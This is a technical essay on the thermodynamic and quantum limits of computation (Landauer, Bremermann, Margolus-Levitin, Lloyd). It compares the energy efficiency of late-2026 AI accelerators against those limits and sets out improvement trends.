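All the energies in the table leave out the equipment. In the experiments with beads and cantilevers, researchers calculated the heat from the recorded motion and the known forces, because 10^-21 joules is far too little to detect with a thermometer. Jun and colleagues count it as an advantage that this method excludes the computer, camera and lighting. It is an advantage for testing the principle, but the method leaves out nearly everything needed to estimate the energy a computer would use. Their 5-milliwatt laser alone used 0.075 joules during a 15-second cycle, about 9 × 10^18 times the 2.1 kT of work that their fit gives for an erasure of that length.

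*Evolutionary design of thermodynamic logic gates and their heat emission* (Whitelam, 2026) estimates that a single arithmetic operation in a digital controller uses more than 10^8 kT, and controlling one bit takes many such operations. A simple operation in CMOS logic uses 10^4 to 10^6 kT. A laboratory bit operating near the limit is therefore far less efficient than an ordinary chip when the controller's energy is included.

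Control can use less energy if the equipment is as small as the bit. In Whitelam's simulations, a device that contained its own controller erased a bit with 99.8% reliability and released 77 kT in total, 44 kT of it from the part that stored the bit. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues, 2026) lists other sources of energy use in real machines, including precise timing, voltage switching, leakage and moving data.

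The philosopher John Norton argues that some of this energy use is unavoidable. In *All Shook Up* (2013) he considers a piston that compresses a gas of one particle. For the compression to waste no energy, the weight on the piston must almost exactly balance the particle's tiny pressure. But a weight that light has its own thermal motion, which moves it up and down by about the full height of the chamber, so the piston never compresses the gas in an orderly way.

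Norton's general argument applies to any process at the scale of molecules. If a process is perfectly reversible, no stage has lower free energy than any other, so thermal motion carries the system back and forth between them. The process finishes reliably only if free energy falls from start to end. For the finished state to be 19 times as likely as the starting state, which is a 95% chance of success if these are the only two options, free energy must fall by kT ln 19, or 2.9 kT. That is about four times Landauer's limit of kT ln 2. For one failure in 10^15, it must fall by 34.5 kT. Norton concludes that Landauer's limit is a poor guide to the energy a molecular computer would need, because suppressing fluctuations takes more than that at every step.

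In *Landauer Defended* (2013), James Ladyman and Katie Robertson defended a proof of the limit by Ladyman and others against Norton. The proof uses a cycle of operations to show that a machine that erased a bit for less than kT ln 2 would break the second law if joined to a one-particle engine that draws work from the heat of its surroundings. Norton had objected that the steps used in this proof would also allow someone to erase a bit without releasing heat. Ladyman and Robertson replied that no cycle made from those steps can do this. If they are right, kT ln 2 is a lower bound. Their reply does not establish that a machine could get close to it, which Norton denies because of fluctuations.

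The experiments do not settle that question, because a large external machine drove each bit. The particle in the feedback trap reliably completed its erasures at close to 0.7 kT, as the standard theory predicts, but the equipment that kept the process moving forward released vastly more heat, as Norton would expect.

For a computer, the minimum energy per bit depends on how many bits share the control equipment. If every bit has to drive its own erasure, the energy loss Norton describes applies to each one, and 35 kT per bit is a reasonable minimum. If one clock drives a million gates, only the clock has to be driven forward reliably, because the gates follow it. A fall of 35 kT in the clock's free energy then adds only 0.000035 kT per gate. This sharing works only if the energy the clock sends to each gate comes back, and ordinary logic loses most of it.

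### A corrected floor for the 8-bit operation

The corrections apply to each of the 320 gates in the simple 8-bit multiplier. The table uses 300 kelvin and one error in 10^15.

| Assumptions | Energy per gate | Energy per multiplication (joules) | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely slow, no control equipment | 0.69 kT | 9.2 × 10^-19 | 1.1 × 10^18 |
| Fast, with almost no friction | 1 kT | 1.3 × 10^-18 | 7.5 × 10^17 |
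| Ordinary logic that loses its signal energy | 35 kT | 4.6 × 10^-17 | 2.2 × 10^16 |
| The same, with control doubling the total | 70 kT | 9.3 × 10^-17 | 1.1 × 10^16 |

The doubling for control is a judgement. It has some support from Whitelam's simulated device, whose controller released about three-quarters as much heat as the rest of the device, but a chip that shares one clock among many gates could need less. Replacing 35 kT per gate with 63 kT, the average for abruptly charged wires, would lower the last figure to 6 × 10^15. About 10^16 operations per joule is therefore a fair estimate of the limit for logic of the present kind, uncertain by a factor of about two either way. This estimate excludes the long wires that carry data around a chip.

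Davidson and colleagues assume that current chips perform 10^13 operations per joule. This floor leaves room for about 3.0 orders of magnitude of improvement over that figure, compared with 5.0 for the same multiplier at the bare limit. Most of the difference comes from the lost signal energy. A design that recovered that energy could go below this floor without breaking any law of physics.

The 35 kT figure and the count of ten erased bits per operation do not apply to the same machine. The multiplier erases only ten bits if it clears its internal results by running backwards, whereas the 35 kT figure is for a machine in which every gate throws its signal energy away. Combining the two is a common error, and it gives about 7 × 10^17 operations per joule.

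## Calculate the maximum speed

A machine that erased no information could in principle avoid Landauer's limit, but quantum mechanics separately limits how quickly any machine can change from one state to another. This second limit depends on how much energy the machine holds, even if it loses none.

### Bremermann's limit

The mathematician Hans Bremermann wanted to know whether a fast enough computer could solve hard problems by trying every possibility. In *Optimization through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), he conjectured that no computer or living thing can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass, including its power supply. He used "process" to mean sending bits through channels inside the machine, such as the connection between the memory and the arithmetic unit, and his figure is the total for all channels.

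He derived it as follows.

1. A machine has to represent information physically. Suppose it uses energy levels, and can tell two levels apart only if they differ by at least ΔE.
2. The best use of a total energy E is to divide it among E/ΔE markers, each of which either holds ΔE or holds nothing. Each marker then represents one bit.
3. Bremermann took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that measuring an energy to an accuracy of ΔE takes a time Δt of at least h/ΔE. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.
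4. The machine can therefore read at most E/h bits per second.
5. By Einstein's equation, a machine of mass m has an energy of mc², so its maximum rate is mc²/h.

One kilogram has a mass-energy of 8.99 × 10^16 joules, and dividing that by Planck's constant, h, gives 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second. Bremermann's published figure is about 50% higher because he rounded up at each step.

Bremermann (1967) argued from frequency instead in *Quantum noise and information*, a paper from a 1965 symposium. A signal of frequency ν comes in quanta, or packets, of energy hν. A single quantum cannot have more energy than the whole machine, which has mc², so no signal in it can have a frequency above mc²/h. Bremermann had pointed out in 1962 that Claude Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives one bit per second for each hertz of bandwidth when signal and noise are equally strong. A channel using all frequencies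 up to mc²/h would then carry mc²/h bits per second, as before.

Bremermann used the limit to show that some searches are hopeless. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process about 10^93 bits, so it could not check all of the about 10^120 possible sequences of moves in chess.

The third step in the derivation is the weak one. Lloyd calls it a fallacy that energy measurements need this minimum time, and credits the physicists Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm with refuting it. Quantum mechanics does limit how soon a system can change into a state that a measurement could tell apart from its earlier one, and physicists call such results quantum speed limits. *Quantum speed limits and the maximal rate of information production* (2019) used one to derive bounds like Bremermann's without his plausibility arguments. Bremermann's formula gives a limit of about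 the right size, although his reason for it was wrong.

### The Margolus-Levitin theorem

A measurement can tell two quantum states apart with certainty only if they are orthogonal, meaning their mathematical overlap is zero. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Margolus and Levitin proved that a system needs a time of at least h/(4E) to reach an orthogonal state, where E is its average energy above the ground state, the lowest energy it can have.

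An older result used the spread in energy, ΔE, instead of the average. But a system can have a small average energy and a very large spread. *100±Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the older minimum time can then be arbitrarily close to zero. The 1998 theorem prevents this because its minimum time depends on the average energy.

The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of states with definite energies E₁, E₂ and so on, whose weights p₁, p₂ and so on add up to 1. The overlap between the state at time t and the starting state is the complex number

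S = Σ pₙ exp(−2πiEₙt/h)

Margolus and Levitin used the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for every x from zero upwards. Applying it to each term gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

When the state becomes orthogonal, the real and imaginary parts of S are both zero. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t is at least h/4E. One joule therefore allows at most 4/h, or 6.0 × 10^33, steps per second.

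A system reaches this rate if it combines equal parts of energy zero and energy 2E, but it then only flips back and forth between two states. A computer usually has to pass through a long sequence of different states. Margolus and Levitin found that each step in such a sequence takes about twice as long, h/2E, so one joule allows 3.0 × 10^33 steps per second. Some later papers quote h/2E as the theorem itself.

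Real systems fall at least slightly short of this limit. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) proves that a system cannot reach the limit exactly if it has some chance of being in every one of its possible states, as thermal noise would leave it.

For the same energy, the theorem's rate is four times Bremermann's.

| What is counted | Formula | Maximum for one kilogram, per second |
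|---|---|---|
| Bits sent through channels (Bremermann) | mc²/h | 1.36 × 10^50 |
| Steps in a long sequence of states | 2mc²/h | 2.71 × 10^50 |
| Flips between two states | 4mc²/h | 5.43 × 10^50 |

The discrepancy is a factor of four, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, and it comes from two separate factors of two. The first comes from the meaning of "energy". Bremermann treated mc² as the most energy the machine could use. Margolus and Levitin showed that a system whose highest energy is E_max can step through a long sequence of states at a rate of E_max/h, which matches his formula. The fastest such sequence uses all energies between zero and the maximum evenly, so the average energy E is half the maximum and the same rate equals 2E/h. The second factor arises because flipping between two states is twice as fast as moving to a new state each time.

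### Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop

Lloyd applied the theorem to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre computer that he called the "ultimate laptop". If all its mass-energy goes into computing, it can perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. He counted flips, which gives the highest of the three figures.

The laptop's memory in bits is its maximum entropy divided by k ln 2. To find the maximum, Lloyd supposed that the whole kilogram had turned into radiation filling the litre. This radiation would have a temperature of 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin, and its entropy would correspond to 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Each bit could flip about 2.5 × 10^19 times per second.

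Lloyd compares such a machine to a thermonuclear explosion. It holds as much energy as 21 million tonnes of TNT releases, all of it as radiation. The radiation would press on the walls at about 300 trillion times atmospheric pressure, and no known material could contain it. The operator would also have to control the exact state of the radiation, because a memory in a random state computes nothing useful.

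Errors make overheating more likely because the laptop has to expel the entropy of every wrong bit, and it can do so only through its surface. Lloyd estimates that it would overheat unless fewer than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even at that error rate, it would take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. He concludes that a real machine would have to run below the maximum speed.

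The figure of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second is also a total for operations done in parallel. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the laptop, and in that time each bit could flip nearly ten billion times. Compressing the laptop would shorten the crossing. But Bekenstein's bound, which limits the information in a region of a given size and energy, implies that a signal takes longer to cross than a bit takes to flip until the laptop collapses into a black hole, when the two times become about equal. The total rate stays the same, but the black hole's memory is only 3.8 × 10^16 bits.

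The limit is much lower when each step depends on the one before. Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, points out that Bremermann ignored the size of the processor. Each step must last long enough for light to cross the machine, and the machine must be large enough not to collapse into a black hole. Together with the quantum limit, these conditions allow at most about 10^43 steps per second, whatever the machine's mass. Bremermann's colleague W. W. Bledsoe had already found a tighter limit for matter no denser than the heaviest metals. He argued that fetching something from memory takes at least 10^-20 seconds.

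### Count only the energy in play

Lloyd gives two reasons why ordinary computers are so much slower than his laptop. Nearly all their energy stays in the mass of their particles, where it isn't used for computing, and they use billions of electrons to register a bit that a single particle could hold. The theorem becomes useful when E includes only the energy involved in changing a bit.

| Energy in play | Joules | Maximum flips per second (4E/h) |
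|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen nucleus in a 10-tesla magnet | 1.4 × 10^-25 | 8.5 × 10^8 |
| kT ln 2 at 300 kelvin | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 1.7 × 10^13 |
| One electronvolt, about one chemical bond | 1.6 × 10^-19 | 9.7 × 10^14 |
| One operation of a 5-nanometre transistor | 10^-16 | 6 × 10^17 |

A device can reach the limit and still be slow. Lloyd notes that quantum computers built from nuclear spins already flip their bits in the minimum time, if E is taken to be the energy of interaction between the spin and the magnetic field. By his formula, a hydrogen nucleus in a strong magnet flips fewer than a billion times per second, slower than the clock of an ordinary chip.

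The energy that Reilly and Lloyd (2025) give for a transistor in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* would allow it to flip hundreds of millions of times faster than current clocks. They attribute the gap to the number of electrons each gate has to move. At one volt, the capacitance they give for the transistor holds about 600 electrons.

One electronvolt is the natural choice for ordinary matter because interactions between electrons and nuclei involve about that much energy. A kilogram contains about 10^25 nuclei. Lloyd calculates that if each stored one bit and changed it 10^15 times per second, the total would be 10^40 operations per second. The maximum is therefore more than ten orders of magnitude lower when the computer doesn't use the matter's mass-energy.

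The theorem's rate of 6 × 10^33 steps per second per joule is based on the energy a machine holds. The machine can use the same joule for every step if it recovers the energy each time. This unit is easy to confuse with operations per joule, which is based on the energy a machine consumes.

If gates do lose their energy as heat, that heat limits their speed to well below the quantum limit. A gate that holds the 35 kT assumed for ordinary logic could flip 8.7 × 10^14 times per second. If it lost that energy at every flip, it would give off 0.13 milliwatts of heat. At that rate, the H100's 80 billion transistors would give off about 10 megawatts.

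Thermal noise also matters more than the quantum limit at present speeds. Flipping a bit two billion times per second requires only 3.3 × 10^-25 joules, less than a ten-thousandth of kT at room temperature. Bremermann calculated in 1962 that quantum effects begin to raise the energy needed per bit only at frequencies above kT/h, which is about 6 × 10^12 per second at 300 kelvin (he printed 4 × 10^12, after rounding). Cooling a machine to one kelvin lowers this threshold to about 2 × 10^10 per second.

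Even in theory, most machines would gain less speed from extra energy than the theorem allows. In *Quantum Frequential Computing*, Woods (2024) studied the system that triggers a computer's gates one after another. If that system is in a classical state, the gate frequency can grow only with the square root of the power, so running a thousand times faster takes a million times the power. Woods proved that if the system is in a specially prepared quantum state, the frequency could grow almost in proportion to the power, even if the data are classical. The whole computer would not need to be quantum, but the result is a mathematical construction rather than a design for a device.

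### Whether energy alone limits speed

The theorem implies a limit on computing only if every operation takes the machine to a distinguishable state. Two physicists have shown that this is not always true.

*Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan 2017) describes a quantum computer that works like a particle moving along a track with one gate at each position. Each gate acts on the data as the particle passes. If the particle were always at one definite position, each gate would produce a distinguishable state and the usual limit would hold. Jordan instead spreads the particle out into a wave as long as the whole program, and extends the track at both ends with gates that do nothing, so that the wave starts before the program and finishes after it.

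Moving such a long wave along by one gate hardly changes the machine's overall state. The machine passes through only about three distinguishable states during the entire calculation, however many gates the program has. The number of operations per second per unit of energy therefore grows without limit as programs get longer. The gates still act in the correct order, although the time at which each one acts is very uncertain.

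Jordan's designs do not allow unlimited speed. If the forces between the parts keep a fixed strength, longer programs lower the energy but never raise the clock speed. Raising the speed at constant energy would take stronger and stronger forces, and Jordan leaves open whether any design could avoid that. It is also unknown whether such a machine could tolerate noise and imperfect parts.

*Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) gives a simpler example. A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, behaves like an arrow that can point in any direction, but a measurement can reliably tell apart only opposite directions. The machine reads a long string of 0s and 1s and turns the arrow by 1/n of a half-turn for each 1. At the end of the string, the arrow's direction represents the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 2n. Remainders of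 0 and n correspond to opposite directions, so one measurement can rule out one of the two with certainty.

An ordinary counter has to flip at least one bit for every 1 in the string. The arrow makes only 1/n of a flip for each 1, so with n = 1,000 each step can be a thousand times faster at the same energy. The final measurement needs a full change of state, but it happens only once. However, the machine can solve very few problems. It can't be used to find the remainder, because most of the arrow's directions are too similar to tell apart.

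Sinitsyn doubts that Jordan's comparison is fair. Jordan's machine simulates a circuit of gates, and Sinitsyn argues that it may need much more energy once it has to correct errors. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) accepts Jordan's main conclusion that energy alone does not determine a maximum speed, and that a realistic limit also needs assumptions about how densely a machine can pack information and how fast signals travel.

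Neither example contradicts the Margolus-Levitin theorem. The limit still holds for conventional chips because their gates store each result as a definite 0 or 1, so every change of output is a change to a distinguishable state. Jordan and Sinitsyn refute the stronger claim that mc² limits the operations of every possible machine. Jordan suggests that signal speed and density could set a limit instead. If bits sit on neighbouring atoms 0.25 nanometres apart, light takes 8 × 10^-19 seconds to pass between them, so a gate joining two neighbours could act about 10^18 times per second.

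### Distance from the limit is not room for engineering

Hardware may stop improving before it reaches Bremermann's limit, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to treat the gap between them as progress still to come. Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009) quotes Levitin as saying that computers would reach the quantum limit in 75 to 80 years if Moore's law continued. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this estimate extremely optimistic and expected Moore's law to last no more than 20 years. Lloyd put the gap between current computers and his "ultimate laptop" at forty orders of magnitude, or 250 years of Moore's law, but thought the trend was highly unlikely to last that long.

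Such extrapolations depend heavily on which energy they include. The Physics Today article gives a gap of 10^16 per unit of energy, which is 53 doublings, or 80 years at 18 months per doubling. Lloyd's gap is 10^24 times larger and includes mass-energy that no laptop could use.

Landauer's limit keeps any machine that erases bits far below Bremermann's limit. Each erasure releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, so a one-kilogram computer at room temperature with a kilowatt of cooling can erase at most 3.5 × 10^23 bits per second. This is 26.6 orders of magnitude below Bremermann's limit, and faster gates would not raise the maximum erasure rate.

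## Measure how far current hardware is from both limits

The best AI accelerators on sale in late 2026 perform about 8 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule. That is about 3.1 orders of magnitude below the practical limit for ordinary logic, and 5.1 below what the same multiplier would achieve at Landauer's limit. Published estimates of the energy gap range from three to eight orders of magnitude, mainly because they are based on different comparisons.

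### Get operations per joule from a data sheet

The calculation is the peak rate divided by the power, but both numbers have to be chosen carefully. For its Rubin chip, NVIDIA lists 50 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second for running a trained model and 35 × 10^15 for training one. The higher figure is "sparse", meaning it counts multiplications the chip skips. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes the method, a "2:4" format that drops up to two near-zero values in every four. Skipping work can be useful, but it doesn't make the remaining arithmetic more efficient, so the "dense" figure of 35 × 10^15 is the right one here.

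Speed depends on the type of number as well as its length. Rubin performs 17.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit floating-point numbers, but 0.25 × 10^15 on 8-bit integers, 70 times fewer.

Power ratings are harder to find. Tom's Hardware puts Rubin at 2,300 watts, while NVIDIA's data sheet assumes 1,800 watts per chip in a four-chip version. AMD (2026) gives a maximum of 2,500 watts for its competing chip, the MI455X. In *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, Google engineers Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) give peak 4-bit rates of 12.6 × 10^15 operations per second for the TPU 8t, mainly for training, and 10.1 × 10^15 for the TPU 8i, mainly for running models. They report up to twice the performance per watt of the previous generation but don't give the chips' power use, so operations per joule can't be calculated.

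It is unclear whether Google's speed figures for the TPU 8i are for 4-bit or 8-bit operations. According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, 1,152 of the chips reach 11.6 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second, or 10.1 × 10^15 per chip. Google gives the same rate per chip for 4-bit operations. Either the chip runs both at the same speed or one of the labels is wrong.

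The table combines NVIDIA's dense peaks at 2,300 watts with the peaks that AMD lists for the MI455X at 2,500 watts.

| Precision | Rubin, per second | Rubin, per joule | MI455X, per second | MI455X, per joule | Practical limit, per joule | Gap for MI455X (orders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 3.5 × 10^16 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 4.0 × 10^16 | 1.6 × 10^13 | 5.4 × 10^16 | 3.5 |
| 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^16 | 7.6 × 10^12 | 2.0 × 10^16 | 8.1 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 3.1 |
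| 16-bit | 4.0 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^12 | 5.0 × 10^15 | 2.0 × 10^12 | 2.4 × 10^15 | 3.1 |
| 32-bit | 1.3 × 10^14 | 5.7 × 10^10 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 1.3 × 10^11 | 5.9 × 10^14 | 3.7 |

The practical limit applies the earlier figure of 70 kT per gate to other precisions. Multiplying two n-bit numbers with the simple long-multiplication design takes 6n² − 8n gates, or 64, 320, 1,408 and 5,888 gates for the four rows. Measured against Landauer's bare limit, every gap would be 2.0 orders of magnitude larger.

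These limits are approximate. On a data sheet, a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. Using that convention and including the 32-bit adder gives about 240 gates per 8-bit operation instead of 320, which changes the gap by only 0.1 orders of magnitude.

AMD advertises a peak 8-bit rate 15% higher than Rubin's. AMD's chip also has a higher power rating, so its advantage per joule is only 6%. If Rubin could reach its own peak rate at 1,800 watts, it would lead by 21% per joule. These differences matter to a buyer but are less than 0.1 orders of magnitude. Both chips are close to the 10^13 that Davidson and colleagues assumed.

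### Correct for the rest of the site

A working accelerator also needs processors to manage it, network switches, cooling and power conversion. NVIDIA rates a rack of 72 Rubin chips at 227 kilowatts, or 3,150 watts for each chip and its share of the rack. AMD's equivalent rack draws at least 245 kilowatts, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026).

Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 5 megawatts for a unit of 1,152 Rubin chips. The unit's 16 racks account for 3.6 megawatts, leaving 1.4 for everything else. The last row of the next table also assumes that a training run achieves 40% of the peak rate, which is typical for large runs.

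| What the figure includes | Power per Rubin chip | 8-bit operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| The chip at its peak rate | 2,300 W | 7.6 × 10^12 |
| Its share of the rack | 3,150 W | 5.6 × 10^12 |
| Its share of the site | 4,340 W | 4.0 × 10^12 |
| The site at 40% of the peak rate | 4,340 W | 1.6 × 10^12 |

The corrections together amount to a factor of 4.7, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. The last row is somewhat pessimistic because chips draw less power when they are waiting. NVIDIA warns that a power rating is for planning and does not predict how much power a workload will draw.

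NVIDIA's own figures for a whole site give a much higher efficiency. NVIDIA lists 7 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second for 40,000 Rubin chips on 100 megawatts, which is 7 × 10^12 operations per joule, almost as many as for the chip alone. The performance figure is the peak rate of one chip multiplied by 40,000. But at the full rating of 227 kilowatts per rack, 40,000 chips would need 126 megawatts before any cooling. NVIDIA is therefore assuming that the chips draw less than their maximum power when it counts how many the site can run, but that they all run at maximum speed when it calculates performance.

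Low utilisation can matter far more than cooling. When a language model writes for one user, the chip reads each of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. Rubin's memory delivers 22 trillion bytes per second, so with 8-bit weights the chip can perform only 44 trillion operations per second, 0.25% of its peak. If its power draw halved, it would perform about 4 × 10^10 operations per joule, 200 times fewer than at its peak. Serving many users together avoids most of this loss, because the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them.

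The chip's peak figure is better to compare with a physical limit, because both leave out cooling and idle time. An estimate of how much computing a power station could support should start from the site figure.

### Why published gaps differ

Four published comparisons give these gaps:

| Source | Energy of | Compared with the minimum for | Gap (orders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* | One transistor switch | 1 bit | 3.1 |
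| Whitelam | One simple logic operation | 1 bit | 4.2 to 6.2 |
| Davidson and colleagues | One 8-bit operation | 10 bits | 6.5 |
| Tkachenko | One 32-bit operation | About 35 bits | 8 |

These gaps are compatible. For example, one 8-bit operation on the MI455X chip takes 1.24 × 10^-13 joules, and the gap to Landauer's limit depends on what we divide that energy by.

- Undivided, it is 7.6 orders above the minimum for one bit.
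- Divided among the ten bits that Davidson and colleagues count, it is 6.6 orders above.
- Divided among the 320 gates of the simple multiplier, it is 5.1 orders above, in the middle of Whitelam's range.
- Divided among the roughly 1,900 transistors in those gates, it is 4.4 orders above.

The forum essay *The next AI winter* gives a still smaller gap because it counts only the energy of the switch itself and assumes that wires and other parts lose nothing. It puts the energy of a transistor on a 2020 chip at 1,175 times Landauer's limit, or about 3.4 × 10^-18 joules. The energy per transistor in the MI455X's multiplier is about 19 times as much. Most of the extra energy goes into wires, memory, clock signals and control circuits.

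One reader of the essay applied its result to a games console that draws 200 watts and performs 10^13 operations per second. The console uses about ten orders of magnitude more energy per operation than the minimum for erasing one bit. Since only three of those orders were left before the physical limit, the reader asked whether a single operation could really take a million erasures. It doesn't need that many, because a simple 32-bit multiplier has about 35,000 transistors, which explains 4.5 of the other orders. The remaining two or so are losses outside the multiplier, which better design could reduce.

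Tkachenko's gap is the largest because he considers 32-bit arithmetic, for which chips use far more energy relative to the minimum. His figure of 10^-11 joules per operation is about right for both chips above. On the MI455X, a 32-bit operation takes 64 times as much energy as an 8-bit one, but his minimum, roughly the energy needed to erase one 32-bit number, is only 3.5 times the minimum that Davidson and colleagues use. If the minimum instead allows one erasure for each of the 5,888 gates in a 32-bit multiplier, his gap falls from 8 orders of magnitude to 5.8.

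Mixing these measures can badly distort a forecast. The essay concluded that conventional computers could become only about a thousand times more efficient. But on top of a thousandfold improvement in the transistor, designers could also cut the energy lost in wires or use fewer transistors for each operation.

### Where the energy goes

Whitelam and Tkachenko both take their energy figures for digital arithmetic from *Computing's energy problem*, a 2014 conference paper by the electrical engineer Mark Horowitz. It is still a standard reference, but its numbers are for an old generation of chips. Whitelam puts the energy for one multiplication and one addition on standard hardware at about 1 picojoule (10^-12 joules). The MI455X uses 0.25 picojoules for the same two operations at 8 bits, including the energy used by the rest of the chip.

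Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google updated the figures in 2021 in *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*. "45-nanometre" and "7-nanometre" are names for an older and a newer generation of chip manufacturing.

| Step | 45-nanometre chips (picojoules) | 7-nanometre chips (picojoules) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 | 1.3 |
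| Read 64 bits from a small on-chip memory (8 kilobytes) | 10 | 7.5 |
| Read 64 bits from a larger on-chip memory (1 megabyte) | 100 | 14 |
| Read 64 bits from off-chip memory | 1,300 to 2,600 | 250 to 450 |

The off-chip figure in the last column is for high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Ordinary memory modules still took about 1,300 picojoules. NVIDIA says the short link between its CPUs and GPUs uses 1.3 picojoules per bit, or about 83 picojoules for 64 bits. Links that leave the circuit board use more energy.

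Moving data uses so much energy because a signal has to charge the whole length of a wire. Ho and colleagues model this energy as the wire's capacitance per metre times its length times the voltage squared. With their upper value for capacitance, 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre, and a supply of 0.7 volts, sending one bit a centimetre across a chip takes about 1 picojoule, 14 times the energy of the 8-bit multiplication in the table.

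Fetching two new 8-bit numbers from high-bandwidth memory for each multiplication would use at least 62 picojoules, nearly 900 times the energy of the multiplication itself. Chips avoid this by reusing each number many times. At its peak rate, Rubin performs about 800 8-bit operations for every byte it reads from off-chip memory. Even so, at the 2021 energy per bit, running Rubin's memory at full speed would take between 690 and 1,240 watts, or 30 to 54% of the chip's power. Rubin's memory is newer and probably needs less.

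Designers can therefore save energy without better transistors by keeping data closer to where the chip needs it. AMD increased one of the MI455X's on-chip memories from 32 to 192 megabytes and lets a single memory read supply several processors. Google tripled the on-chip memory of the TPU 8i to 384 megabytes, so that more of a model's record of the conversation can stay on the chip. Shorter numbers also save energy, since moving a 4-bit number takes half as much as moving an 8-bit one.

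### The distance to Bremermann's limit

Bremermann's limit for one kilogram is 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second. If an MI455X with its cooling plate weighs a kilogram, its speed of 2.0 × 10^16 8-bit operations per second is 33.8 orders of magnitude below the limit.

This treats a whole operation as one bit. If each of the multiplier's 320 gates processes one bit per operation, the chip handles 6.4 × 10^18 bits per second and the gap is 31.3 orders of magnitude. Including the mass of the chip's share of the rack would widen the gap again, by 1.3 orders of magnitude if that share weighs 20 kilograms.

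Ordinary logic cannot close most of this gap because erasing bits releases heat. Even an MI455X running at Landauer's limit on the same 2,500 watts would close only 5.1 of the 31.3 orders of magnitude.

### How fast efficiency is improving

Koomey's law is the observation that the number of computations per joule has doubled at a fairly steady rate since the first electronic computers. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found in 2011 that this number had doubled every 1.57 years since 1946. Ho and colleagues put the total gain by 2023 at roughly a quadrillionfold, or 50 doublings in 77 years, which is almost the same rate. At that pace, efficiency improves tenfold about every five years.

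Progress has slowed since about 2000. Koomey later estimated that energy efficiency doubled about every 2.6 years after that. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips was improving by about 40% a year. At that rate, efficiency doubles about every two years and grows tenfold about every seven.

Recent chips fit this rate only if the comparison allows different precisions. The H100 went on sale in 2022, and four years of 40% annual improvement would make its successor 3.8 times as efficient.

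| Comparison of H100 with Rubin | H100, per joule | Rubin, per joule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit on both | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^12 | 1.2 times |
| 8-bit on both | 2.8 × 10^12 | 7.6 × 10^12 | 2.7 times |
| Shortest format on each (8-bit, then 4-bit) | 2.8 × 10^12 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 5.4 times |

The 16-bit row understates what the transistors could do, because NVIDIA has concentrated on circuits for shorter numbers. AMD's chips show the same pattern. ServeTheHome reports that the MI455X has four times the 4-bit and 8-bit rates of its predecessor, the MI355X, and twice the rate in most other formats. The MI455X also draws more power than the MI355X, which drew up to 1,400 watts, so it does 2.2 times as many operations per joule in the short formats and 1.1 times as many in the others.

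Manufacturers also report much larger gains in useful output. NVIDIA projects that a server with eight Rubin chips will produce ten times as many tokens per megawatt as one with eight of the older B200s. Rubin's dense 4-bit peak is about four times the B200's, but it uses 2,300 watts compared with the B200's 1,000, so its peak efficiency is only about 1.7 times as high. Faster memory and links probably explain part of the gap between that figure and the projected tenfold gain. In the projection, Rubin also skips near-zero values, while the B200 does the full arithmetic.

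AMD aims for a 20-fold gain in efficiency per rack between 2024 and 2030. That would require improving by 65% a year, well above Epoch AI's trend, though a target for a whole rack can include savings in networking and memory as well as from shorter numbers. Shorter numbers cannot provide such gains for much longer, because only two halvings remain, from 4 bits to 2 and from 2 to 1, and models might not work at all with so little precision.

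## Estimate how far conventional chips can go

The practical limit of about 10^16 8-bit operations per joule includes only the energy used by logic gates. Wires also use much of a real chip's power, so a limit for whole chips has to include them, as Ho and colleagues' model does. Their central estimate is that conventional silicon could become 150 to 300 times more efficient than the best accelerators of 2026, give or take a factor of five.

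### The model and its inputs

The model adds the energy lost in transistors to the energy lost in wires:

E = QN + CLNV²

E is the energy of one 4-bit operation, Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, N is the number of switches per operation, and V is the supply voltage. Ho and colleagues assume that every switch also charges one wire, with a capacitance of C per metre and an average length of L.

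| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q (joules) | 3 × 10^-20 | 1.7 × 10^-19 | 10^-18 |
| Switches per operation, N | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance, C (farads per metre) | 2 × 10^-11 | 6.3 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^-10 |
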